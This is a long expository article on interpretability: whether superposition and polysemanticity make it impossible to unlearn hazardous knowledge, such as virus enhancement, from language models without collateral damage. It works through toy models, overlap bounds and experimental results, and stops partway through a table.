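# Superposition and polysemanticity as obstacles to deleting dangerous knowledge from neural networks

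## The argument and the terms it uses

Superposition and polysemanticity are ideas from interpretability, the field that studies what trained neural networks compute and how. In superposition, part of a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share space. Polysemanticity, a symptom researchers often see alongside superposition, is when a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Both ideas matter for AI safety because developers would like to delete dangerous knowledge from a language model (a network trained to predict text), such as how to make a virus more transmissible, while leaving everything else alone. If the network stores dangerous and harmless concepts partly on top of one another, perhaps nobody can remove the dangerous ones without damaging the harmless ones. People usually make this argument in a sentence or two, which hides how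 many separate claims it depends on.

### Why developers want to delete knowledge

A language model learns a great deal of what is in its training text, which includes virology papers and write-ups of software exploits. Developers usually guard against misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, but the knowledge stays in the model, and attackers keep finding prompts ("jailbreaks") that get around the refusal. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a main reason for removing the knowledge itself, since a jailbroken model cannot reveal knowledge it does not have. The benchmark is a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry.

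The case is stronger for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Whoever runs such a model can disable the refusals, the monitoring and any other intervention, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out, but any knowledge stored in the parameters remains.

Choosing what to delete is difficult even before anyone edits the network. Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is textbook material, such as the fact that ransomware is a type of malware. The middle is expert material, such as reverse genetics, the protocols for reconstructing viruses. The highest includes instructions for making smallpox and the means to attack a power grid. They planned to remove the middle level, on which the highest depends, and keep as much of the lowest as possible. But a developer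 who removes the middle level knowingly gives up some beneficial knowledge. That level includes work on viral vectors, which helps gene therapy, and in cybersecurity the same deletion may hurt defenders as much as attackers.

There are also reasons to doubt that deletion makes a model much safer. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) notes that fine-tuning, meaning further training on a modest amount of new data, can rapidly undo a deletion made after the main training run. A model ignorant of biological threats can still answer questions about them when someone pastes in the relevant textbook. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model may rebuild a deleted ability from harmless knowledge it has kept. These serious objections concern whether the deletion lasts and whether it helps, while the argument from superposition concerns whether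 anyone can delete the knowledge cleanly in the first place.

### What a clean deletion would be

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. The developer specifies the job with two collections of data. The forget set stands for the knowledge to remove (papers on enhancing viruses, perhaps), and the retain set stands for the knowledge to keep. Practical methods then look for parameters θ that make the following sum as small as possible:

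L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

The first term is small when the model has lost the knowledge in the forget set, and the second is small when it still does well on the retain set. The developer chooses λ to set the trade-off between them. If some setting of the parameters minimised both terms at once, any positive λ would lead to it, so the choice of λ would hardly matter. The argument from superposition gives a reason to think that no such setting exists.

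Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, from whom this formulation comes, also wrote down what a perfectly selective deletion would achieve. Let K(θ, e) be a score between 0 and 1 for how well the model knows about some item e. After the developer has removed a set of items Q, the score should be small for every item in Q and unchanged for every item outside it. Barez and colleagues call the second half of this requirement locality. Collateral damage is any failure of it: a loss of knowledge or ability that the developer meant to leave intact. (Losing help with viral vectors is therefore a price and not collateral damage, if the developer put viral vectors on the list.)

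A second standard, common in the literature, is a little softer. Its ideal is the model that would have resulted from training on everything except the forget set. Such a model might be somewhat worse at immunology because it was never trained on the virology papers, but that would not count as damage under this standard. The argument is that the harder standard, "surgical" deletion, which removes the target and changes nothing else, is unattainable.

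### Neurons, features and directions

A neural network is a series of layers that each perform a fairly simple calculation. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights (the parameters that training adjusts), and outputs a new list. A neuron is a unit that produces one number in this new list, called its activation. The whole list is the layer's activation vector. A layer with m neurons has an activation vector with m entries, which can be pictured as an arrow in m-dimensional space.

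A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "mentions a virus", but the term is hard to define precisely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which shaped the modern theory of superposition, considers three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Elhage and colleagues use the last, though they concede that it is slightly circular. This imprecision matters because the argument begins by counting features.

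The usual working assumption is that a network stores each feature along its own direction in the layer's space. Write w_a for the direction of feature a, scaled to length one, and f_a for the feature's value on a given input, which is zero when the feature is absent. With d features in all, the activation vector h is a sum:

h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_d w_d

The idea that neural networks represent features as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known support comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". The idea remains a hypothesis, and the argument from superposition depends on it throughout, because superposition is an overlap between feature directions.

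A later layer has to recover the feature's value from h, and the value it obtains is called the readout. The simplest readout is the inner product w_a · h, computed by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. It measures how far h extends along w_a. The inner product of two feature directions is called their overlap. Because both directions have length one, their overlap equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and 1 or −1 when they lie on the same line.

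For example, a layer with two neurons might store "mentions a virus" along w_1 = (1, 0) and "is written in French" along w_2 = (0.5, 0.866), which is 60 degrees away. Their overlap is 0.5. For a French recipe for onion soup, the French feature is 1, the virus feature is 0, and the activation vector is w_2. The readout for French is 1, which is correct, but the readout for viruses is 0.5 when it should be 0. For a French article about influenza, both features are 1, and the virus readout is 1.5 instead of 1.

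The surplus 0.5 is interference, the part of one feature's readout that comes from other active features whose directions overlap with it. In general,

readout of a = f_a + the sum, over all other features b, of f_b (w_a · w_b)

so each active feature contributes its own value multiplied by its overlap with a. Elhage and colleagues describe the effect from the other side: when features are only nearly orthogonal, one of them activating looks like others slightly activating. Later layers can filter out some of this, and they have less to filter when few features are active at once. Whether that rescues surgical deletion is a question about sparsity (each feature being active on few inputs) and needs separate treatment.

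The first neuron in the same two-neuron layer is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features. Its activation is 1 for an English text about viruses and 0.5 for a French text about soup, so someone watching only that neuron would see it fire for both. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the possibility of such neurons back to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1981.

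A layer uses superposition when it stores more features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions, and later layers can still recover them. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes recovery part of the definition, which excludes a layer that has mixed its features so thoroughly that later layers can't use them. The example above has only two features in two dimensions, so it is not yet superposition. Those features could be stored at right angles instead of 60 degrees apart. Adding a third feature, "gives cooking instructions", would make overlap unavoidable, because three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to one another.

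### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. A layer of a large network stores more features than it has dimensions (d is greater than m).
2. Some of the feature directions must then overlap.
3. Removing one feature changes the readouts of the features that overlap with it.
4. The change is large enough to matter for what the model can do.
5. What changes includes harmless knowledge, and overlap is the reason that it changes.

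Therefore nobody can remove dangerous knowledge from such a network without collateral damage.

Only premise 2 is pure mathematics. A space of m dimensions holds at most m directions that are all at right angles to one another, so with one more feature, at least two must overlap (how much they overlap, and how evenly the overlap is spread, takes more work to establish). As Shi and colleagues note, having more directions than dimensions does not guarantee that every feature overlaps with another. Premise 2 therefore allows the virus feature to have a dimension to itself.

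Premise 1 is a claim about real networks, and it is hard to check because nobody has a full list of the features in a large model. Whether premise 3 is true depends on what "removing" means. It follows from geometry if the edit is fixed, meaning that it applies the same linear change to every input's activations. The French direction partly points along the virus direction, so a fixed edit that removes everything along the virus direction also removes that part of French. A conditional edit acts only to the extent that the unwanted feature seems to be present, so it could in principle leave the soup recipe unchanged.

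Most informal versions of the argument treat premise 5 too quickly. Suppose that deleting virology makes a model worse at immunology. The cause could be incidental overlap, where two distinct features have overlapping directions because the network has too few dimensions to separate them. It could also be shared content, where both subjects draw on the same knowledge, such as how a virus gets into a cell. Deleting that knowledge would hurt immunology even in a network with dimensions to spare. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes collateral damage to shared content, namely the vocabulary and lines of reasoning that hazardous and benign tasks have in common. Researchers often use "entanglement" for any sharing of structure between two domains of knowledge, which covers both causes. The term is useful, but a finding that entanglement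 does harm doesn't fully settle premise 5, because either cause could be responsible.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The conclusion has a strong version, that some collateral damage is unavoidable whatever method the developer uses, and a weak version, that damage is likely and serious.

The labels are slightly misleading, because the strong claim need not be the more worrying one. A deletion that changed one unrelated answer in a million would support the strong claim, but no developer would worry about it. The weak claim could be true of every method now in use and false of the next one. The two claims also require different evidence. Establishing the strong claim takes a proof that covers every possible edit, and a single clean deletion would refute it. Testing the weak claim takes measurements on actual models. Premise 4, about the size of the change, is irrelevant to the strong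 claim, but the weak claim depends almost entirely on it.

Most people who have made the argument in writing hold the weak version. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, describe it as a widespread, long-held intuition among interpretability researchers that no controlled experiment had directly tested before their own. As they state it, the more structure the two domains share, the worse the trade-off between forgetting and retaining. This claim concerns entanglement in general and does not single out incidental overlap.

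Barez and colleagues come closest to an official statement from the safety side. They reason that because abilities are spread widely through a network, changing neurons "could affect multiple capabilities simultaneously". They list robust methods for handling features in superposition, while preserving each feature's independent function, among the tools still to be developed, which suggests they don't think such methods are impossible. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) is just as guarded, saying that unlearning "might damage entangled representations and adjacent knowledge". Shi and colleagues explain the geometric step, in which a change along one direction also changes the projections onto overlapping ones, and conclude only that this can make targeted editing difficult.

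Li and colleagues (2026) argue more firmly that, because superposed items share directions, a parameter update aimed at one also shifts the others, including items that nobody asked to remove.

For the strong claim in its pure form one has to go to a neighbouring problem, knowledge editing, where the aim is to replace a fact (an out-of-date office-holder, for instance) and not to delete a subject. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, started from the formula behind several leading editing methods and worked out what n successive edits do to some other fact j that the model already holds:

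shift in what the model stores for j = p(1, j) δ_1 + p(2, j) δ_2 + … + p(n, j) δ_n

Here δ_i is the change that edit i makes to its own target, and p(i, j) measures the overlap between the representations of the two facts, after a rescaling that evens out the spread of the activations. If every p is zero, the edits leave fact j unchanged. Hu and colleagues therefore concluded that perfectly lossless editing is possible only where knowledge representations do not overlap. But in the language models they examined, the values of p cluster sharply near zero, so one edit should do only slight damage to a typical unrelated fact. They worry that this damage accumulates. Models edited with the standard methods deteriorate badly after dozens or hundreds of edits, and removing a whole field of knowledge is plausibly more like making hundreds of edits than one. Their derivation also covers only one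 update formula, so their conclusion may not hold for unlearning methods that work differently.

Cai, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, proved a broader result for networks that sort inputs into classes. Under simplifying assumptions about how the activations are distributed, every fixed linear edit that makes the forgotten classes indistinguishable from one another must disturb the retained classes by at least a certain amount. That minimum is zero only when the directions that separate the forgotten classes are orthogonal to everything the retained classes rely on. This proves the strong claim for fixed edits of this kind. The paper also proves that the bound does not apply to conditional edits, and that a conditional edit applied to exactly the right inputs would delete the classes without affecting the rest. The strong claim is therefore doubtful as a claim about every possible edit,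 and how much of it holds for a language model depends on how reliably an edit can recognise dangerous inputs.

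## Shared neurons and overlapping directions are different things

A developer can edit a direction that runs across many neurons instead of deleting whole neurons, and a layer's feature directions can all be at right angles even when its neurons are thoroughly polysemantic. But people often state the argument from superposition in terms of neurons. They say that if one neuron responds to both viruses and French, nobody can delete the knowledge of viruses without damaging the French. Barez and colleagues' warning about changing neurons has this form. This version of the argument is the easiest to picture, but it is also the easiest to answer because it assumes that edits must delete whole neurons.

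### A rotation makes neurons polysemantic

Take the virus and French features again, in a layer with two neurons. If each feature has a neuron to itself, their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Now rotate both by 45 degrees:

w_virus = (0.707, 0.707)

w_French = (−0.707, 0.707)

An English text about viruses gives both neurons an activation of 0.707. A French recipe gives the first neuron −0.707 and the second 0.707. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the overlap between the directions is still −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. Shi and colleagues, who use this example, conclude that polysemantic responses depend on the coordinate system, while a rotation leaves the overlaps unchanged, so they define superposition by directions.

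To remove the virus feature, subtract the part of the activation vector that lies along its direction:

h′ = h − (w_virus · h) w_virus

For a French article about influenza, h is (0, 1.414) and the virus readout is 1. The edit gives h′ = (−0.707, 0.707), which is the vector for a French text that mentions no virus. The edit changes the activation of both neurons without damaging the representation of French.

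Switching off the first neuron works much worse. The virus text and the French recipe both become (0, 0.707), so later layers can no longer distinguish them. Each text gives a readout of 0.5 for both features, which means that switching off the neuron removes only half of the unwanted feature and also removes half of the harmless one.

Whether a network's structure favours keeping features on separate neurons depends on the layer. Many layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. This makes the neuron axes special, and researchers call them a privileged basis. The residual stream of a language model (the running total that each layer reads from and adds to) has no such step. Rotating everything in it, and the neighbouring weights to match, would leave the model's computation essentially unchanged. The stream's individual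 coordinates therefore tend to look polysemantic with or without superposition.

### Sharing a neuron when there is room to spare

Features can also come to share a neuron by chance. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) showed that this happens even in networks with enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and called it incidental polysemanticity.

*Incidental polysemanticity*, the group's preliminary write-up, analyses a small model with d features and at least as many neurons. The network receives one feature at a time, encodes it in the neurons, and is trained to reproduce it through a ReLU. Training also penalises the total size of the activations, a form of regularisation that favours using few neurons.

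Write w_ak for the weight of feature a on neuron k. All weights start out random. Leaving aside interactions between features, training increases the size of w_ak at a rate proportional to that size, while the penalty reduces it at a constant rate λ. So a weight grows only if

|w_ak| > λ / (1 − ‖w_a‖²)

where ‖w_a‖ is the length of the feature's direction so far. Large weights grow and small ones shrink. As the length approaches one, the threshold rises, until a single neuron carries the whole feature. The winner is usually the neuron that happened to have the largest weight at the start.

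Two features sometimes start with their largest weight on the same neuron. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and the neuron stops representing at least one of them. If the signs are opposite, one feature makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative. The ReLU at the output then discards the unwanted negative signal, so the sharing doesn't hurt the network's performance and persists through training.

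Any two features have a 1/m chance of starting on the same neuron, and about half of those pairs have opposite signs. With roughly d²/2 pairs, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about d²/(4m). For 256 features, this formula predicts 64 such neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. The group's experiments over that range fitted the formula fairly well. Adding neurons is therefore an inefficient fix, since the sharing persists until the number of neurons is roughly the square of the number of features. As a less demanding fix, the group suggests duplicating a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to the incoming ones, and training for a few more steps in the hope that the copies diverge.

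The model is artificial, and its network never receives two features at once. A commenter on the write-up predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features often appeared together. The group replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely appear together, but agreed that someone should test the prediction. The penalty on activations is also uncommon in modern training, although Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can have the same effect. Nobody knows how much of the polysemanticity in large language models is incidental.

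### What switching off a neuron does

The accidental case differs from the rotated one in how a feature can be deleted. If two features accidentally share neuron k with opposite signs, their directions lie on the same line and their overlap is −1. Switching off the neuron destroys both features, and so does a fixed edit along either direction, though lack of room is not the cause. A conditional edit that zeroes only the neuron's positive activations removes one feature and keeps the other.

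By contrast, a two-neuron layer that represents three features has too few neurons to give them all orthogonal directions. Suppose the directions are 120 degrees apart, with the first feature along (1, 0) and the others along (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). Switching off the first neuron destroys the first feature and reduces the readout of each of the others by a quarter. Switching off the second neuron leaves the first feature intact but makes the other two indistinguishable, because both now produce the vector (−0.5, 0).

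In general, switching off neuron k subtracts w_ak h_k from the readout of feature a, where h_k is the neuron's activation. If a is the only active feature, it loses a fraction w_ak² of its readout. The squared entries of a direction of length one add up to 1, so deleting one neuron removes 1/m of a feature's readout on average across the m neurons, regardless of how the directions are arranged or how much they overlap. In these examples, the most damaging single deletion completely destroys two features, and it happens in the layer with more neurons than features.

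A researcher who deletes neurons and finds collateral damage has therefore not shown that the layer stores more features than it has dimensions (premise 1). The converse does hold, because if there are more features than neurons and every feature has a nonzero weight on some neuron, at least one neuron must respond to more than one feature.

Counts of shared neurons are also hard to interpret. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) took the 30 per cent of neurons in GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model) that were most active for each class in a dataset, and measured how much these sets overlapped. For IMDB, whose two classes are favourable and unfavourable film reviews, the overlap was over 60 per cent. But a neuron that is highly active on any film review would count as shared. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies another confound, which is that the inputs that make a neuron fire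 for several concepts may simply contain the same word.

### Masking neurons or suppressing activations

If the problem is partly the choice of unit, more precise edits should do less damage. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, tested this on Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B and an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They tried to remove concepts defined by categories in five standard datasets, such as nouns, sports news or a particular emotion.

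The blunt method, full masking, sets every neuron that is highly active for the target concept to zero. In Gemma that meant the top 20 or 30 per cent of neurons. The group's own method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), instead considers how active each neuron is. Given an activation x, it estimates the probability that x came from the target concept c and not from one of the others:

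π(x) = p(x | c) / (the sum of p(x | c′) over all concepts c′)

It then multiplies the activation by 1 − π(x) if x is within 2.5 standard deviations of the neuron's average for c, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Suppose a neuron's activation is usually around 40 for sports and 80 for business. APP aimed at sports would suppress activations near 40 and keep those near 80. APP edits each neuron separately, and the edit depends on the neuron's activation.

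The table gives the results for Gemma's own neurons, with accuracy losses in percentage points. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a rise indicates damage.

| Concepts | Masking: loss on target | Masking: loss on others | Masking: perplexity rise | APP: loss on target | APP: loss on others | APP: perplexity rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 71.0 | 59.4 | 22.9 | 27.6 | 5.1 | 0.57 |
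| News topics | 28.4 | 18.7 | 16.9 | 35.6 | 0.8 | 0.39 |
| Emotions | 12.6 | 8.7 | 17.4 | 6.6 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 36.4 | 19.4 | 10.9 | 12.6 | 1.3 | 0.08 |
| Named entities | 25.9 | 12.5 | 23.6 | 9.2 | 1.2 | 0.20 |

APP did far less damage, but it also removed less on four of the five datasets, so some of its advantage may come from being a weaker edit. On encyclopedia categories and named entities, masking produced a wider gap than APP between the loss on the target and the loss on everything else. News topics provide the cleanest comparison, because there APP removed more of the target and the other topics still lost less than one point. The pattern was the same in the DeepSeek model, where masking raised perplexity by 1.4 to 6.9, compared with 0.03 to 0.27 for APP, and APP again removed less on four of the five datasets.

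Fereidouni and colleagues also applied both methods to directions learned by a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a much larger set. The hope is that each direction corresponds to a single feature. In Gemma, with the sparser of the two largest autoencoders, APP removed more of the target on every dataset than it had on neurons, and perplexity rose by at most 0.34. But masking the learned directions outright did not help for parts of speech, where the target and the other categories each lost 67.6 points. In the DeepSeek model, APP on learned directions raised perplexity by 1.3 to 7.1, much more than it had on neurons. Good units seem to help most when the edit also accounts for how active they are, but even then the edit can damage the model.

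These conditions made deletion easy, because the group edited the models only at the last step before the output, and only at the word where the model gives its answer. An edit there can stop a model from naming a category without removing the underlying knowledge of that category. Most of the figures also come from a single run.

### Removing a gender cue through learned directions

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) compared neurons with learned directions more directly. They built a classifier on a small language model, Pythia-70M, to decide whether a biography describes a professor or a nurse. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier learned to rely heavily on gender. They then tried to remove this reliance without using any biographies of female professors or male nurses.

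Their method, SHIFT, first found the 67 learned directions that contributed most to the classifier's decisions. A person then inspected the text that activates each one, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. For comparison, the researchers removed 55 neurons instead. They gave this baseline an unfair advantage by choosing the neurons using balanced data, in which gender and profession are independent.

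| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender (50 is ideal) | Profession accuracy in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The worst group is whichever of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses the classifier handles least well. Removing neurons helped somewhat, but the classifier could still identify gender nearly three-quarters of the time. Marks and colleagues had also planned to run SHIFT itself on neurons, but gave up because a human inspector could make sense of almost none of them. They found a similar difference on a grammar task that involved matching verbs to subjects. Fewer than 100 learned directions and leftover error terms accounted for most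 of the model's performance on that task, while it took around 1,500 neurons to explain half of it.

The result is weaker evidence about deleting knowledge. SHIFT changed what information one classifier could use, and the researchers checked for harm only on that classifier's own task. Their autoencoders also missed 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations, and SHIFT provides no way to inspect that remainder.

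The dataset may also have been too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a later critique, reports experiments that removed the gender cue without a sparse autoencoder. If individual words carry most of the cue, success here is weak evidence that the method would work on a subject like virology, which draws on many connected ideas. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the task in three language models and found similar accuracies for SHIFT and for a method that needs less computation to choose directions. That makes the result look more reproducible but doesn't answer the objection, because the biographies came from the same dataset.

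### The version about directions

Both groups use "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of an activation vector, including coordinates of the residual stream, where the axes have no special status. Given the rotation example, we would expect poor results from deleting such coordinates. The success of learned directions is just as ambiguous. It would occur if the features were orthogonal and merely rotated away from the neurons, but it could also occur if they were in superposition with small overlaps.

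The neuron version of the argument is therefore a sound objection to methods that delete neurons, but to little else. A developer can answer it by choosing a better unit than the neuron. That doesn't answer the version about directions, because the overlaps are the same whichever coordinates the developer uses. That version still needs evidence for premise 1. A list of what each neuron responds to doesn't provide it because, as Shi and colleagues point out, such a list gives neither the number of features nor the angles between them.

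## How much overlap is unavoidable

Elhage and colleagues had no full list of a large model's features to measure, so they generated artificial data in which they knew every feature. They trained small networks on this data and looked at the direction each feature ended up with. These toy models show when training produces superposition. The smallest possible size of the overlaps is a separate question, which can be answered exactly using geometry.

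### A network with too few dimensions

Each input to the toy model is a list of d feature values. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m dimensions and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = f_1 W_1 + f_2 W_2 + … + f_d W_d

output for a = ReLU(W_a · h + c_a)

The vector W_a points along the feature's direction, but training sets its length as well. The length is close to one if the network represents the feature and close to zero if it ignores it. The constant c_a, called a bias, shifts the readout up or down. Training looks for the vectors and biases that minimise the average, over many inputs, of

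the sum, over all features a, of I_a (f_a − output for a)²

where I_a is the importance of getting feature a right.

In one experiment, a network had only two dimensions in which to store five features of differing importance. When all the features were always active, it stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored the four most important features in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions along the same line. At 90 per cent it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Larger versions, with 20 features in 5 dimensions and 80 features in 20, followed the same progression. The less important features began sharing dimensions first.

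None of this happens without the ReLU. For a purely linear network, the loss behaves like the sum of two terms:

the sum over a of I_a (1 − ‖W_a‖²)² + the sum over a ≠ b of I_a (W_a · W_b)²

The first term shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their vectors overlap. In a linear network, the second term always outweighs the gain from an extra feature once all m dimensions are in use, so training keeps the m most important features and drops the rest.

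The ReLU removes the negative half of the interference. Suppose only feature b is active, with value 1. The output for feature a should be 0, but it is ReLU(W_a · W_b + c_a). If the overlap W_a · W_b is negative, the ReLU returns 0 and there is no error, which is why opposite pairs work so well. The pentagon also has some positive overlaps, of about 0.31. In that case, training produces slightly negative biases, which cancel small positive readouts, and slightly longer vectors to compensate for what the biases subtract.

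### Which features end up sharing

The change from ignoring a feature to storing it in superposition is abrupt. The smallest case, two features in one dimension, shows why. Say the second feature is the less important one, each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S, and there are no biases. The network could ignore the second feature, which costs I_2 p/3 on average, because the square of a random number between 0 and 1 averages one third. Or it could store the two as an opposite pair. That costs nothing unless both are active, and then each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values, for an average cost of (I_1 + I_2) p²/6. The pair is cheaper when

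p < 2 I_2 / (I_1 + I_2)

If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the switch happens when features are active about 18 per cent of the time. At that point the best W_2 jumps between 0 and −1. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing. They trained ten networks at each combination of importance and sparsity and saw similarly sharp boundaries. However, the calculation compares only two candidate solutions. Shi and colleagues mention that Tom McGrath did an exact calculation and found another solution at low sparsity, in which two important features point the same way and the network confuses them.

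Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned this into a theory of how a network divides up a limited space. They define the capacity of a feature as

C_a = ‖W_a‖⁴ / (the sum, over all features b including a itself, of (W_a · W_b)²)

The capacity of a feature whose vector has length one is 1 divided by (1 + its total squared overlap with the other features). Elhage and colleagues call this quantity dimensionality, and it can be read as the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and two features pointing in opposite directions have 1/2 each. The capacities of all the features add up to at most m, the number of dimensions.

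If extra capacity always helps, training should keep allocating it to whichever feature reduces the loss most per unit. At the best allocation, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a whole dimension to itself if extra capacity would reduce the loss by more than that amount all the way up to a full dimension, and it gets no capacity if the reduction would never be that large.

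Scherlis and colleagues worked out the cut-offs for a simple network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features. The answer depends on kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature that has been scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Kurtosis is high for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large. Write κ for the kurtosis, v_a for the feature's weight in the sum, and λ for the benefit at which capacity runs out. Then feature a

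- has a dimension to itself if v_a > λ
- shares if v_a lies between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ
- disappears if v_a is lower still.

When the kurtosis κ is 3, as it is for a bell curve, the middle range vanishes and no features share dimensions. A feature that is active on one input in a thousand, with positive and negative values of equal size, has a kurtosis of 1,000. Such features share dimensions over a range of importance that spans a factor of about 500.

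Papers on enhancing viruses are a tiny part of a language model's training text, and predicting them correctly does little to reduce its average error. Features specific to that subject are therefore unlikely to get their own dimensions. If the model stores them at all, they probably share dimensions with other features. Premise 2 on its own allows the virus feature to be orthogonal to everything else. The theory gives some reason to doubt that it is, although this extrapolates from very small networks.

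### Pentagons, pairs and blocks

To see the arrangements on a larger scale, Elhage and colleagues trained toy models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The features did not spread out in a shapeless cloud. Their capacities clustered at a few fractions, each belonging to a regular figure:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
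| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

(A square antiprism is a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees.) The 30-dimensional space contained many of these small figures, each in its own block of dimensions at right angles to the others. A feature in a pentagon therefore interfered only with the other four features in that pentagon.

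How much two features overlap depends partly on how often they appear together. When two features always appeared on the same inputs, training tended to put them at right angles. If there was no room for that, it pointed them in similar directions, and with even less room it merged them into one. Features that never appeared together ended up pointing in opposite directions. In a ten-dimensional model with two groups of ten features, where the members of each group always appeared together, features were nearly at right angles to others in their own group and overlapped with those in the other group. If language models work the same way, virology features should overlap less with one another than with features from subjects that rarely come up alongside virology.

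It is uncertain how far these results carry over to real networks. Elhage and colleagues thought the regular figures seemed "too elegant to be true" and were probably at least partly a quirk of the toy model. The quadratic network of Scherlis and colleagues supports that suspicion, since its best solutions put all the features that share dimensions in one large block, where any of them may interfere with any other. This matters for deletion because a large block can spread interference thinly over many features, whereas small blocks concentrate it on a few.

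### The minimum total overlap

However training arranges the directions, their total overlap is too large to ignore. Suppose there are d directions of length one in m dimensions, with d greater than m, and let w_ak be entry k of direction a. Shi and colleagues prove the lower bound on overlap using eigenvalues, but it also follows from adding up squares.

1. The squared entries of each direction add up to 1, so those of all d directions add up to d. Let T_k be the part of this total that falls on dimension k. Then T_1 + T_2 + … + T_m = d.
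2. For any two dimensions k and l, let A_kl be the sum, over all directions a, of w_ak w_al. When k and l are the same dimension, this is just T_k.
3. Square every overlap w_a · w_b, including those of directions with themselves, and add up the squares. Multiplying out and changing the order of addition shows that the total equals the sum of all the A_kl².
4. Leaving out the terms where k and l differ can only lower that sum, so the total is at least T_1² + T_2² + … + T_m².
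5. If m numbers add up to d, their squares add up to the least when the numbers are all equal to d/m. The total is therefore at least m (d/m)² = d²/m.
6. Each direction's overlap with itself is 1, which contributes d to the total. Subtracting that leaves the overlaps between different directions:

the sum, over all ordered pairs a ≠ b, of (w_a · w_b)² ≥ d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m

Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have pairwise overlaps of −0.5, or 0.25 when squared. Counting the overlap of a with b and of b with a separately gives six ordered pairs, so the total is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, which equals the bound of 3 × 1/2. The pentagon also meets its bound exactly, at 7.5. The bound sets the lowest possible total but does little to determine how that total is divided among the pairs. Four features in two opposite pairs at right angles also meet their bound, with a total of 4, but each feature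 overlaps completely with one other and not at all with the remaining two.

Dividing by the number of ordered pairs, d(d − 1), gives the smallest possible mean squared overlap. The largest overlap must be at least as big as the square root of that mean, so

largest |w_a · w_b| ≥ √( (d − m) / (m(d − 1)) )

This is the Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974. When there are far more features than dimensions, it is very close to 1/√m.

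Now take a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a common width for models with several billion parameters, and suppose that it stores a million features. The total squared overlap per feature is at least

(1,000,000 − 4,096) / 4,096 ≈ 243

on average, as much as 243 exact copies of the feature's direction would produce. But that total is shared among 999,999 other features. Spread evenly, it comes to an overlap of about 0.016 each, an angle of just over 89 degrees. The average capacity is at most 4,096/1,000,000, or about one 244th of a dimension per feature.

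| Features in 4,096 dimensions | Least possible root-mean-square overlap | Least possible squared overlap per feature | Greatest possible average capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.0110 | 1 | 0.5 |
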